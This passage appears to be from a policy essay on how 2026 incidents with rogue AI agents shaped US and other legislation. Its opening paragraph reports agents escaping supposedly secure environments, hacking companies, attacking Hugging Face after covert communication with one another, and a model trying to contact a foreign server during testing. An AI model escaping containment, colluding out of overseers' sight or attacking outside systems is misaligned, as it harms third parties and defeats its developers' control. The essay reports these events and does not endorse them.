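A trigger tied to public release would have missed the most important incidents of 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure, and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, after communicating covertly with one another. More incidents followed in the autumn. bdnews24's *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) describes a letter in which Maria Cantwell,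 a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, cited rogue AI that disrupted banking services and a Chinese-developed model that tried to connect to a server in China while the Canadian company Cohere was testing it.

These incidents weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that an AI system that pursued its goals recklessly would fail early, because it would have to prove itself in low-stakes settings before anyone gave it access to anything important. The agents did misbehave early, before release, but they still harmed outsiders. The incidents also change what follows from the view that regulation should wait for demonstrated harm, because agents have now caused such harm, though nothing like a superintelligence has.

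Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened, and some quickly proposed legislation. In September two members of the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and company networks (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). A bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack someone (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

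Those two bills deal with exactly what the agents did, so it is fair to credit the incidents with them. Other proposals had different causes. According to unnamed sources, three senators, including the Republican leader John Thune, were negotiating a broader safety bill in September, mainly because of an Anthropic researcher's resignation (LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). A spy scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added momentum to the push for tighter limits on chip exports.

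*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that November's elections changed the prospects of all these bills by giving Democrats majorities in both houses from January. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some of them were probably thinking about their electricity bills, so the result isn't quite a mandate for safety rules. Since the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus that plans to investigate the causes of future incidents. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models.

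By early December none of this had become law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports no clear consensus on what a final bill would contain or whether it should override state laws. The leading ideas include continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for some companies' systems. Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier development to give Congress time to legislate.

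The executive branch preferred voluntary measures such as September's White House accord, and President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Hiscott and colleagues also report that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, so outsiders can't check what it measures. After the Hugging Face attack, company leaders Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk went further than the government by calling for a coordinated slowdown.

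Outside Washington, much of the regulation and oversight that applied to the incidents already existed. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duty to report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. California passed its disclosure law the same year. Britain's October Budget included a £40 million unit to investigate rogue agents, which looks like a response to the summer's incidents, but AISI had been testing frontier models since 2023.

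Research alone seems to have influenced American policy much less than the break-ins did. In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack, Bengio said that tests had begun to provide evidence for dangers that had been only theoretical, including deception. He said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that the next step was up to policymakers. The following month, the White House sent Congress its priorities for AI legislation. According to AP, the list covered child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and public education, none of which concerns AI that escapes its developer's control.

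Five months is a short time for Congress, and the next Congress may well act. But legislators who respond mainly to dramatic events will sometimes respond to the wrong ones. In November, while senators were warning about AI attacks, a run of outages halted air travel in the United States and interfered with some services at JPMorgan Chase. The country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computer systems.
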